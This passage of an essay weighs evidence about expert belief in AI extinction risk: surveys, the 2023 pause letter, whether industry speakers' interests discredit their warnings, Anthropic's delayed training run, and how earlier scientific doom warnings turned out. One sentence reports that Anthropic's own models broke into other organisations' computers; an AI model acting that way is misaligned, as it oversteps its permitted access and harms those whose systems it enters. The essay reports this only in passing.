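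Field's sample is too small to support strong conclusions on its own. It included at most about ten safety researchers, most of them from one fellowship programme in Cambridge, and this group's views stood out most from the rest. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry.

### What a signature means

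A signed letter seems a simpler measure of opinion, because everyone who signs it puts their name to the same words. In the spring of 2023, Struckman and Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), checked whether the signatories of that March's pause letter believed what they had signed. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), they wrote to 143 early signatories, made up of the first hundred with public email addresses and nearly every early signatory from MIT. They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people.

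Almost none of the 37 signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. A large majority did not "envision the apocalyptic scenario that some parts of the document warn about", as one anonymous signatory put it. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought that both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One signatory admitted that they had not read the whole text.

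Signatories who had reservations about the letter signed it because they wanted to slow the race between companies, push regulators to act or get the public's attention. Many of them were worried about misinformation, lost jobs or the concentration of power. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter gave companies a justification for being cautious. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in Johannesburg, described signing as weighing whether one agrees with the document on average.

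The study was coursework, with what it describes as an "exceptionally small sample size and unabashed sampling bias". The letter had more than 50,000 signatures by then, so the 37 people in the study were fewer than one in a thousand, and signatories who were embarrassed by the text may have been more or less willing to talk. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to the views of all signatories. But a few clear cases are enough to show that signing the letter does not imply agreement with its text, and these cases come from the prominent early signatories who gave the letter its credibility.

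The number of signatures on the pause letter is a poor estimate of how many experts expect a catastrophe. Some people may have signed it for other reasons, and others who fear extinction may have refused because they thought a pause would not work. The one-sentence statement of May 2023 is better evidence, because its signatories can hardly have overlooked the word "extinction", but they could sign it without thinking extinction was likely.

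### Insiders, forecasters and the public in 2026

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. This is a much better guide to opinion inside the industry than one resignation. But it is a policy request, which a person could support out of fear of extinction, cyberattacks or mass unemployment. The number of signatures doesn't show how likely the signatories think extinction is, or how many colleagues chose not to sign.

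Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap*, published that October, reported that 91 per cent of the company's staff who responded thought AI would be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of US adults. This question is only about capability, and a person could answer yes while looking forward to benefits such as new cures. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so most of the gap is about how far present progress will continue.

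The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a standing panel of experts and superforecasters since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and gave written reasons, which partly answers Dietterich's complaint that people who take such surveys do no careful analysis. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) covers AI's impact on society, the length of tasks on METR's benchmark, and when AI might outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047.

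These dates are far later than the AI Futures Project's, and they seem hard to reconcile with the optimism of Anthropic's staff. Part of the difference is that the milestones differ, since making one great discovery requires much less than beating good professionals at everything from law to accountancy. The experts and superforecasters also gave very similar dates, whereas in the 2022 tournament they were far apart on extinction from AI, so groups that agree on when the technology will arrive can still disagree about whether it will kill anyone.

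Panel results can also mislead when organisers misreport them. In *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute misreported a question about the speed of AI progress, and it corrected the report after readers noticed. The question asked panellists to predict how the panel would later judge that speed. Expecting 30 per cent of the panel to choose a scenario is different from giving that scenario a 30 per cent chance.

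Each of these groups is partly self-selected, since members' opinions influenced whether they joined. This can have a large effect on the results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a question adapted from Grace's to an audience at Harvard before the event began. The mean answer was 50.5 per cent, compared with 16.2 per cent among researchers, and the median was between 40 and 60 per cent, compared with 5 per cent. The wording was slightly different and more than two years had passed, but people who choose to attend an event about existential risk mostly take it seriously.

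In the same way, people's views on AI affect which professional groups they join. In a comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, titotal pointed out that somebody who thinks human-level AI is far off has little reason to become a leader in AI safety. Critics who worry about present harms often call themselves AI ethicists and would not attend a summit on "existential security". People who doubt that AI will become very powerful are less likely to apply to AI companies, and some of those who fear it most refuse to work there or, like Coxon, leave.

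### Agreeing to worry, disagreeing how much

Researchers agree much more about whether the risk deserves attention than about its size. In Field's survey, 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 per cent agreed that people generally overstate those risks. At least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both statements, which are compatible because a risk can be real and still be exaggerated.

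Grace and colleagues found the same split in their larger survey. Seventy per cent of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, and 54 per cent called the problem of AI doing exactly what people ask for, instead of what they want, very important or among the most important in the field. Yet 55 per cent thought that other people's concerns about future risks from AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research. Even among the 68 per cent who thought good outcomes more likely than bad, nearly half gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance.

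Risk advocates can fairly cite these results as evidence that more than a fringe takes the danger seriously. But the results don't show agreement that extinction is likely, because a researcher who puts the risk at 2 per cent and one who puts it at 50 per cent can both want more safety research. Critics are also wrong when they treat the lack of an agreed figure as a sign that researchers are unconcerned.

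## Whether the speakers' interests discredit the warning

Many of the people who warn of extinction work for AI companies, own shares in them or have recently left them. Critics have suggested that these speakers may want to advertise a powerful product, win rules that hold back competitors, raise their own standing, or keep decisions about AI with the people who build it. A speaker could have one of these motives without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

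### Extinction as a sales pitch

Coxon told readers that his warning was not a marketing stunt. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, replies that it can be both alarm and advertising. Serazio, who chairs the communication department at Boston College, argues that AI companies need vast capital, so they must seem to be selling something immensely powerful. He writes that if AI can wipe out civilisation, it can surely handle some work emails. He considers talk of doom part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not", but accepts that the risks may be real. Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, calls stories like *AI 2027* "practically marketing materials" for OpenAI and Anthropic, which want investors to think that human-level AI is close.

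Nobody has shown that extinction warnings bring in customers or capital that a company would not get by describing what its AI can do, and some evidence suggests otherwise. Serazio studied more than seventy commercials for AI and reports themes of empowerment and efficiency. AI shares fell after Amodei's September essay. Nvidia's value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in about two years, during which Huang told *The New Yorker* that AI was no different from a microwave oven.

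Capability does attract investors. In its filing for the stock-market listing, Anthropic described a "virtuous cycle" in which each Claude model helps to build the next, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. The physicist Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, complains in The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) that the company's leaders warn the public that this process could cause extinction and boast of it to investors as an advantage. The two statements are compatible, since a process can be both profitable and dangerous. But an investor who hears both may well take the warning as a boast, and that is enough to support Serazio's claim.

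### Rules that favour the leaders

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules or officials meant to restrain it. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser on AI, has made this charge most persistently. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) recounts that in May 2025 he called superintelligence beyond human control and widespread job losses "legitimate things to worry about", but said there was no evidence for the level of hype. That October he accused Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". When Amodei asked the industry to slow down in September 2026, Sacks told him to go ahead and slow down, because Anthropic and OpenAI led the field and needed nobody's permission. In the same post, reprinted in Townhall's *David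 Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he added that both companies had commercial reasons for caution, because they could face huge lawsuits if their models enabled a damaging cyberattack and because customers want predictable products.

A second opinion piece, Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), describes how safety rules could help a leading company. Audits are a fixed cost, so a $2 million audit, for example, would take 20 per cent of a start-up's $10 million revenue but 0.02 per cent of a larger company's $10 billion. Amodei's September essay leaves out legal liability, which would cost the leaders more because it grows with the harm a product does.

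A company pressing for rules that burden its rivals more than safety requires would suggest capture, and there is some evidence of this. The Korean news site OhmyNews reports in *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?* that, after Amodei published a second essay in November, Sacks released details of a bill that he says Anthropic's lobbyists are promoting. The bill would cover models trained with 10^25 calculations, about a hundredth of what the leading models use. Sacks thinks a start-up that adapted an open model of that size would presumably have to obey the full rules. However, the European Union's AI Act uses the same number to identify models that may pose systemic risks, so the choice could be innocent.

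A leaked draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress is harder to defend. Zvi thought it was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Nathan Calvin objected that the bill also seemed to make it extremely difficult for the government to block a dangerous system. These provisions would do more to help AI companies in general, to the public's detriment, than to help Anthropic against start-ups.

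In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asks for a law that would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve its successors. The law would restrict the companies with the best models first. Critics can explain even this by self-interest, but their accounts conflict. Sacks describes two companies that dominate the field and claim a widening lead, while OhmyNews suggests that Amodei wants everyone to slow down because Google is catching up. Since critics can infer self-interest whether the lead is growing or shrinking, the inference is poor evidence about what Amodei wants.

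### Standing and control

When more than 1,100 AI company employees asked in July for help in pacing development, some critics called it "virtue signaling", according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). To show that people warn for the sake of their standing, a critic would need signs that they adjust their estimates to win approval. The evidence about Coxon shows only that he, or people helping him, planned the publicity, as anyone with an important message might. Townhall notes that *The Wall Street Journal* published its exclusive 18 minutes before his post, and Wilcox (2026), in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom*, writes that a communications firm was seeking interviews for him. Marks's remark that senior people usually express greater worry fits the status explanation better than this evidence does, since juniors may copy what their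 seniors admire, but it fits equally well with senior people knowing more.

On the day the Center for AI Safety released its one-sentence statement, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the greatest risks of technology have come from people who used it to accumulate wealth and power. They wrote that the industry leaders who signed the statement had proposed rules that would "further cement their power", and that such people want both to profit from the technology and to be trusted to protect the public from its dangers.

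One test is whether the companies' proposals leave the companies in charge. Anthropic has invited outside evaluators from METR to work in its offices, and Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) replies that bank supervisors have power because the government sends them and can impose heavy fines. Karpf predicts that evaluators who earn a fifth of what the Anthropic employees beside them earn will eventually apply for jobs there. His objection is sound for the voluntary scheme, but in November Amodei also asked for mandatory testing and for government power to block dangerous training, which would take decisions away from companies like his. The leaked bill is a reason to wait and see what Anthropic supports once Congress starts writing the details.

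Some writers extend the charge to campaigners outside the companies. Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing* treats the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed treaty as part of a power grab. But under the treaty, governments would gather AI chips into monitored facilities, so the power would go to them rather than to the institute. Any law gives somebody power, so rejecting the treaty on that ground would mean rejecting all regulation.

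### Sincere belief with something to gain

A sincere person could have all four motives. To prove deceit, a critic would need private statements that contradict the public ones, and nobody has produced any from Anthropic's leaders. Several people who distrust the company accept that its leaders are sincere. Karpf thinks Amodei has a conscience and believes what he says, but puts his commercial ambitions ahead of his worry, since he was not worried enough to delay the listing. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, concluded from years of weighing corporate claims that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". Goertzel, who is trying to build human-level AI himself, prefers to explain Amodei's call as self-deception in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (2026).

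A career can bias a sincere belief in a particular direction. Someone who runs an AI safety company has an incentive to believe that the danger is grave but that careful people can manage it. If the risk were negligible, the company's caution would be pointless, and if disaster were nearly certain, he ought to stop. In November Amodei wrote that the right choices could make the risks "very small". Liron Shapira, a commentator whom Albergotti quotes, calls this position "tractability washing". Zvi observes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei has to take it, because nothing else would justify the company's strategy.

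Company interest is therefore a better reason to doubt Amodei's reassurance than his alarm. Lazar and colleagues proposed a test of such alarm, which is that leaders who believed current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone would shut down their data centres. Amodei's case weakens this test, because he can keep building without hypocrisy if he believes that others would build anyway and that his company lowers the risk. It is impossible to know whether he would believe this if he ran a different company.

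### What the replies establish

Risk advocates answer that the warnings are older than the companies. Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, and Amodei was working on AI risks by 2016, while Anthropic was founded in 2021. The companies therefore did not invent the danger to sell products, though they may still have used it for that purpose. Some of the people who gave early warnings also had interests at stake. Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence in February 2015. In June, while helping to found OpenAI, he joked that AI would probably end the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. By late 2023 he said he did not think people would go extinct. Advertising does not easily explain why his warnings faded as his company grew, unless he had needed the fear only to attract early support.

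Academics and departing staff give the same warning, some of them at a financial cost. Coxon said he left before his equity vested. Kokotajlo refused to promise not to criticise OpenAI when he left in 2024, although he expected to lose equity that he said made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep it. People rarely give up money for a marketing campaign, so these cases are good evidence of sincerity.

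Leaving a company does not remove every interest, though. A former employee may still own shares or take a job that depends on public concern. Steven Adler, who left OpenAI and told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns were only a first step, co-founded a non-profit that works on AI standards. Kokotajlo now runs a forecasting group whose reputation is tied to early dates, and Bengio leads a non-profit that develops safer AI. Townhall reports that Coxon once held a scholarship from the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic who also funds AI safety work. These interests do not make the warnings insincere, but resigning is not enough reason to call someone disinterested.

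AI companies' lobbying against regulation is weak evidence that they aren't seeking rules that favor them. Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. Their opposition to this one bill suggests that they don't welcome every safety law, but a company trying to capture regulation would also fight laws that hurt it and support those that help it.

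Finally, a speaker's motive for giving a warning does not make the warning false. Some of the harshest critics of the companies' motives accept this. One of them, Noah (2026), calls Trump a fool in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* for saying that AI needs no regulation, but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Motive still matters to people who cannot assess the evidence themselves and have only the speaker's word.

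### Anthropic's delayed training run

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay, which he called "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into stronger ones.

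An action is good evidence of sincerity if an insincere company would lose too much by taking it. By that standard, the delay is weak evidence. In the AI Futures Project's model, it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because other research continues (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The group thinks this is a slight underestimate. It expects a larger effect from the 14-day wait, which, if Anthropic kept it up, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

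These figures measure the benefit to safety, and the cost to Anthropic could be larger if a later model loses customers to a rival. Investors showed no sign of expecting that. The shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day, though Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that index funds had to buy them that afternoon, so nobody can say how much the essay contributed. The post also notes that Anthropic's October filing disclosed a delay of "more than a month" as a risk to investors. It treats the delay as real because false statements in a prospectus carry legal penalties, but nobody outside the company can check the dates. Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model from February to June is a better example of caution that hurt the company. Amodei says it gave up much of a lead of several months, though Zvi suspects that circumstances sometimes forced the company to wait.

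### The statement calling Anthropic unsafe

On 18 November, the day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public while racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about. They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". They cite, among other things, its decision in February to drop its promise to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Mint, the Center for AI Safety also alleges that the company tried to weaken bills in California and New York.

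The organisation behind the best-known extinction warning attacked the company that warns most, just before that company's share sale, which would be odd if such warnings were mainly advertising for AI companies. The list of signatories is even odder, because it includes Soares, who thinks extinction is nearly certain, as well as Pinker and Marcus, who do not. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Guillaume Verdon, a well-known advocate of faster AI development, also signed. Some signatories have interests of their own, such as Igor Babuschkin, who runs an AI start-up, and Thomas Wolf, whose company Hugging Face distributes open models that compete with Claude.

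People who disagree about extinction could all sign the statement because it concerns Anthropic's conduct, so it isn't evidence for either side about the size of the risk. However, the statement does make it hard to treat everyone who warns of extinction as part of one commercial interest.

### Those who gain by dismissing the risk

People who call the risk a fantasy often have as much to gain. Huang sells the chips the industry runs on, so a slowdown would reduce his sales. Sacks and Andreessen are venture capitalists whose firms invest in technology start-ups, which they say safety rules would crush. In 2016, Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta has spent heavily on AI, called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg had invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg did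 not want lawmakers to think companies like Facebook would do harm.

Sceptics also have commercial and non-commercial motives. LeCun left Meta to found a company that is developing an alternative to language models, so he gains if people think language models are a dead end. Marcus has built much of his public standing on doubting the industry's claims. Like risk advocates, sceptics can reply that many of them held their views before they had money at stake, and that academics with nothing to sell share those views. Critics who bring up Amodei's shares but not Huang's are applying the objection selectively.

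### How much to discount a warning

The arithmetic of testimony can include a motive. The earlier figures, a 60 per cent chance of a warning if the danger is real and 20 per cent if it is not, suit a disinterested expert. Let m be the chance that an interested speaker would warn whatever the truth. The likelihood ratio becomes

(m + 0.6(1 − m)) / (m + 0.2(1 − m))

For a listener who started at 1 per cent, one warning then has these effects:

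| Chance of warning regardless of the truth (m) | Likelihood ratio | Probability after one warning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2.9% |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.3% |
| 90% | 1.04 | 1.04% |
| 100% | 1 | 1% |

Even a moderate motive removes most of the warning's value as evidence. A self-interested warning would be a reason to feel safer only if speakers warned more readily when the danger was unreal, as a company might if its product were disappointing. Otherwise, the warning is at worst worthless as evidence. The same reasoning applies to Huang's reassurances, which should barely lower anyone's estimate of the danger if he would give them anyway.

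A warning that goes against the speaker's interests can carry extra weight, but only if the expected loss reduces warnings from unconvinced speakers by a larger proportion than warnings from convinced ones. If the prospect of losing equity cut the chance of a warning from 60 to 30 per cent when the danger was real, and from 20 to 5 per cent when it was not, a warning would go from being three times as likely when the danger was real to six times as likely.

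Nobody knows m for Amodei or Huang, and it differs from one claim to the next. Anthropic's report that its own models broke into other organisations' computers was embarrassing and legally risky, so the company's interests give little reason to doubt it. Its assurance that it can make the risks very small should be discounted heavily, because its business depends on it. Its leaders' warnings of extinction fall between the two, since they attract some investors and recruits and alarm others. A listener might reasonably give such a warning half the weight she would give the same words from a retired academic, though she need not discount an argument she can check for herself.

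## How earlier warnings from eminent scientists turned out

People often ignore extinction warnings on the grounds that scientists have predicted doom many times and been wrong. In The American Conservative's *Will AI Kill Us All?*, the writer remembers practising for nuclear war under a school desk, then hearing about nuclear winter, and then about climate change. This history left the writer a little sceptical of the warning about AI, but not enough to dismiss it. Nuclear war may have been a real danger even though it has not happened, so it is a poor example of a failed prediction. Scientists' predictions that specified what would happen, and roughly when, provide a better test.

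### Ehrlich's famines

When Paul Ehrlich published *The Population Bomb* in May 1968, he was a Stanford entomologist known to other biologists for his work on how butterflies and flowering plants evolve together, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation*. Ehrlich (1968) announced that the battle to feed humanity was over. He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, which he extended to the 1980s in the revised edition of 1971. He also predicted that at least ten million people, most of them children, would starve in each year of the 1970s.

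Ehrlich started from two trends. The time it took the world's population to double had shrunk from about a thousand years to 35, and food production in poor countries was falling a little further behind population each year. He called it absurd to extend the first trend for centuries, but thought the next nine years would probably decide the outcome.

Ehrlich's figure of ten million starvation deaths a year implied at least 100 million over the 1970s. The famines of that decade listed in the World Peace Foundation's *Historic Famines* (2024) killed 3 to 5 million people in total, depending on how much of the Nigerian civil war is included. According to the foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality*, great famines, those that kill 100,000 people or more, caused fewer than 9 million deaths between 1970 and 2022, compared with about 130 million in the century before. These totals exclude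 children who died of chronic hunger outside a famine. The world death rate includes those children, and it fell by about a quarter between 1970 and 1990, although Ehrlich had written that nothing could prevent it from rising substantially.

Ehrlich's population trend was fairly accurate. If the 1970 population of 3.7 billion had doubled in 35 years, it would have reached 7.4 billion in 2005, and the true figure was roughly 6.5 billion. His mistake was to conclude that this growth would cause mass starvation. *Remembering Paul Ehrlich* attributes the absence of the famines he predicted mainly to the green revolution, in which governments and research institutes spread high-yield wheat and rice, pesticides and farm machinery through poor countries. War or government policy played a large part in many of the famines that did happen, including Cambodia's under the Khmer Rouge.

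Ehrlich had written that hundreds of millions would starve whatever crash programmes anyone began, so his defenders cannot say that his warning prevented the disaster. Norman Borlaug, who won a Nobel peace prize for his part in the green revolution, shared the worry about population but thought that better crops had given the world some time. Ehrlich knew a great deal about how populations grow but much less about plant breeding or economics. In 2015 he told *The New York Times* that his language would be even more apocalyptic if he were writing then. According to *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary*, his emphasis on population growth influenced oppressive policies.

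### Sagan and the Kuwait oil fires

Carl Sagan was working much closer to his own field. He was an astronomer who studied planetary atmospheres, and in 1983 he and four colleagues proposed that smoke from burning cities after a nuclear war would darken and chill the Earth, an effect they called nuclear winter. In January 1991, when Iraq was threatening to set fire to Kuwait's oil wells, he applied similar physics to the smoke those fires would produce.

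Sagan explained the mechanism in *A Weapon Beyond Control* (Los Angeles Times, 1991). Soot absorbs sunlight and heats the surrounding air, which rises and carries the soot higher, where it lasts longer and travels further. He thought the smoke might cover South Asia and perhaps 20 to 40 per cent of the Northern Hemisphere. A single night of frost could then destroy the Asian rice crop. He compared the dimming to that caused by the 1815 eruption of Tambora in Indonesia, which led to a "year without a summer". He admitted in print that he could not be certain, though he thought the danger likely enough to affect war plans. He was bolder on television, where, according to Discover (1992), he said that the effects would be "very similar" to Tambora's and that for South Asia they seemed to be "in the cards".

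Iraqi troops then ignited 610 wells and other facilities, more than the 363 wells Sagan had written about. In May and June 1991, scientists flew two research aircraft through the smoke. Hobbs and Radke, in *Airborne Studies of the Smoke from the Kuwait Oil Fires*, reported that the effects outside the Gulf region were probably small. The fires gave off about a twentieth of the soot that some worst-case predictions had assumed, and the smoke was less black than expected, partly because much of it was salt from underground brine. Sunlight heated the smoke, but it never rose above about 6 kilometres, less than halfway to the stratosphere. Clouds and rain probably removed most of it within days.

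Sagan was right about conditions near the fires, where the thickest smoke let through only about 10 per cent of the sunlight. He was also right to reject King Hussein of Jordan's warning that carbon dioxide from the fires would speed up global warming. *Kuwait Fires Failed To Bring Doomsday* (1992) reports that the fires neither warmed nor cooled the globe. Sagan later conceded in his book *The Demon-Haunted World* that not much smoke had reached the stratosphere and that Asia had been spared.

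The forecast for Kuwait was separate from nuclear winter even at the time, although critics sometimes treat its failure as a refutation of nuclear winter. A January report in Stars and Stripes (1991) described the expected disruption as far less serious than the nuclear winter scenarios. Measurements of the fires are evidence both for and against nuclear winter. Two pools of burning oil in Kuwait turned 1.6 and 2.8 per cent of their fuel into soot, while nuclear winter calculations had assumed between 3 and 10 per cent for petroleum. But the combined smoke was, if anything, slightly darker than those calculations assumed for burning cities. The Kuwait fires were also too weak to push smoke through the stable layers of air above the Gulf. Smoke from Canadian forest fires in 2017 did rise from about 12 to 23 kilometres as sunlight heated it, so the mechanism is real. Researchers still disagree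 about how much soot burning cities would produce and how high it would go.

### Molina and Rowland on ozone

In 1974 two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that chlorofluorocarbons, the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer that protects life from ultraviolet light. They were newcomers to atmospheric science, so they too had strayed from their field, but they had learned the relevant chemistry. The gases are so stable that nothing in the lower atmosphere destroys them. They drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms, which react with ozone:

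Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out unchanged and can react again, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Molina and Rowland used this chemistry and the rising production of the gases to predict a gradual loss of ozone over decades.

Eleven years later, the British Antarctic Survey reported that spring ozone above one of its stations had dropped by more than a third. The leading models had not predicted a hole over Antarctica because they left out reactions on the surfaces of icy cloud particles. The warning was right about the cause but did not predict where or how fast the worst damage would occur. In 1987 governments agreed to limit the gases, and that year aircraft measured chlorine compounds rising sharply where ozone fell. Molina and Rowland shared a Nobel Prize in 1995. The United Nations Environment Programme later credited the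 agreement with preventing some 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts, according to slides from the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013).

### Two warnings still in dispute

The Club of Rome, a think tank, commissioned *The Limits to Growth* (1972) from a young team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led by Donella and Dennis Meadows. The team built a computer model in which population, food, industry, resources and pollution affected one another, and ran it under different assumptions. In the model, population and industry collapsed during the twenty-first century if nothing changed, but early limits on growth let them level off.

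*The Limits to Growth* (1972) presented scenarios, which the team said were not exact predictions. One table estimated how long resources would last if consumption kept growing exponentially. It gave 20 years for known oil reserves and 50 years if reserves were five times larger. Critics often misread the first figure as a forecast that oil would run out by 1992. Economists such as William Nordhaus had a better objection. They thought the model gave too little room to new technology and to rising prices, which lead people to use less of what is scarce. Later comparisons found that the world had followed some of the scenarios quite closely. However, the scenarios with and without a collapse look much alike until about 2020, so the match does not yet show which is right.

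The year 2000 problem is disputed for a different reason. To save memory, programmers had long stored years as two digits, so a computer might mistake 2000 for 1900. Engineers could predict this without extrapolating from a trend, because they could set a computer's clock forward and watch what failed. Forecasts of the wider economic effects had much weaker support. Edward Yardeni, the chief economist of a large investment bank, put the chance of a severe worldwide recession at 70 per cent, an estimate that tests on computers could not support.

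Companies and governments spent some $300 billion on repairing the Y2K bug, by a common estimate, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Sceptics point out that countries such as Italy and Russia, which did much less, also escaped serious trouble. Defenders of the repairs reply that those countries relied less on old software and could use fixes that others had already developed. Some errors did cause harm, as when a laboratory in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women because its computer got their ages wrong. The repairs surely prevented more errors of that kind, but nobody knows whether they prevented a disaster.

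### Rutherford's "moonshine"

Eminent scientists have also dismissed things that soon happened. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the world's leading nuclear physicist, told a scientific meeting that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". *The Times* reported the remark without qualification (Backreaction, *Advent calendar #23*, 2011). *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) gives a version in which Rutherford limited it to "the means at present at our disposal" and "our present knowledge".

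On those terms he was right. His laboratory had split lithium atoms by firing protons at them, and each split released about 17 million electron volts. But only about one proton in 100 million hit its target. If each proton carried a million electron volts, the experimenters put in roughly six million times as much energy as they got out. Many others were equally doubtful. In 1936 Niels Bohr said that the more physicists learned, the more remote practical nuclear energy seemed.

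The method they lacked used neutrons, which a nucleus does not repel because they have no electric charge. Not long after Rutherford's speech, the physicist Leo Szilard realised that if a neutron could make an atom release further neutrons, the reaction would keep itself going. He kept the idea secret. In December 1938 chemists in Berlin found that neutrons split uranium, and less than seven years later an atomic bomb destroyed Hiroshima.

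The historian John Jenkin argues that Rutherford privately foresaw nuclear weapons and publicly played down the possibility to delay them. Around 1930 Rutherford did tell a British defence official that nuclear research might one day matter to the country. But he had told a friend that he slept soundly, because if atoms could release their energy explosively, it would have happened long ago in the Earth's history. That reasoning applies only to natural events, not to a bomb made of purified uranium. Badash and colleagues show that some scientists judged the prospect better. The chemist Frederick Soddy had warned since 1903 about the explosive energy in matter, and Frédéric Joliot-Curie predicted nuclear chain reactions in his Nobel lecture of 1935. A layperson judging by fame alone could have found a distinguished physicist to support either view.

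### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Famous cases like these can support almost any conclusion, so a systematic review is more useful. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner's chapter in a 2013 report for the European Environment Agency, examines 88 cases in which someone claimed that regulators had overreacted to a health or environmental risk. Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts in universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, but most of the cases came from a few books by critics of regulation.

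They counted a case as a false alarm only if it met two conditions. Authorities had to have acted against the suspected risk, and later evidence had to show with at least "high confidence", meaning 67 per cent or more, that the activity did not pose it. Their list of cases divides as follows:

| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 |
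| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 |
| Action against one risk could create another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

Hansen and Tickner classed four of the warnings on the critics' lists as false alarms: a maize disease, the sweetener saccharin, irradiated food and the 1976 swine flu scare in the United States. They classed ozone loss and global warming, which were also on the lists, as real risks.

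The swine flu scare involved both extrapolation and authority. At Fort Dix in New Jersey, twelve soldiers fell ill and one died from a virus that resembled the influenza of 1918. Some scientists believed that major epidemics came every eleven years and that deadly strains returned after sixty or seventy, and both patterns pointed to an outbreak that winter. President Gerald Ford consulted leading experts, who voted unanimously to vaccinate the entire population. But researchers in Britain gave the virus to six volunteers, and four developed only minor symptoms. The epidemic never came, and officials suspended the programme after about 40 million people had been vaccinated, because the vaccine appeared to raise the risk of a rare neurological disease. Hansen and Tickner think the decision was defensible, given how many people an epidemic could have killed, but they criticise the officials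 for not openly discussing a proposal to stockpile the vaccine and wait.

Only 4 of the 88 cases, or 4.5 per cent, met the definition, but this is not the share of warnings that turn out false, because most of the other cases were unsettled or excluded for some other reason. Of the 32 cases that Hansen and Tickner judged real or false, one in eight was false. They also left out false warnings that regulators did not act on, such as the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, which frightened many British parents out of vaccinating their children. If all eleven warnings that led to no regulation were false, the share would rise to 15 out of 43, or about a third. That is too high, because at least one of the eleven concerned the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women.

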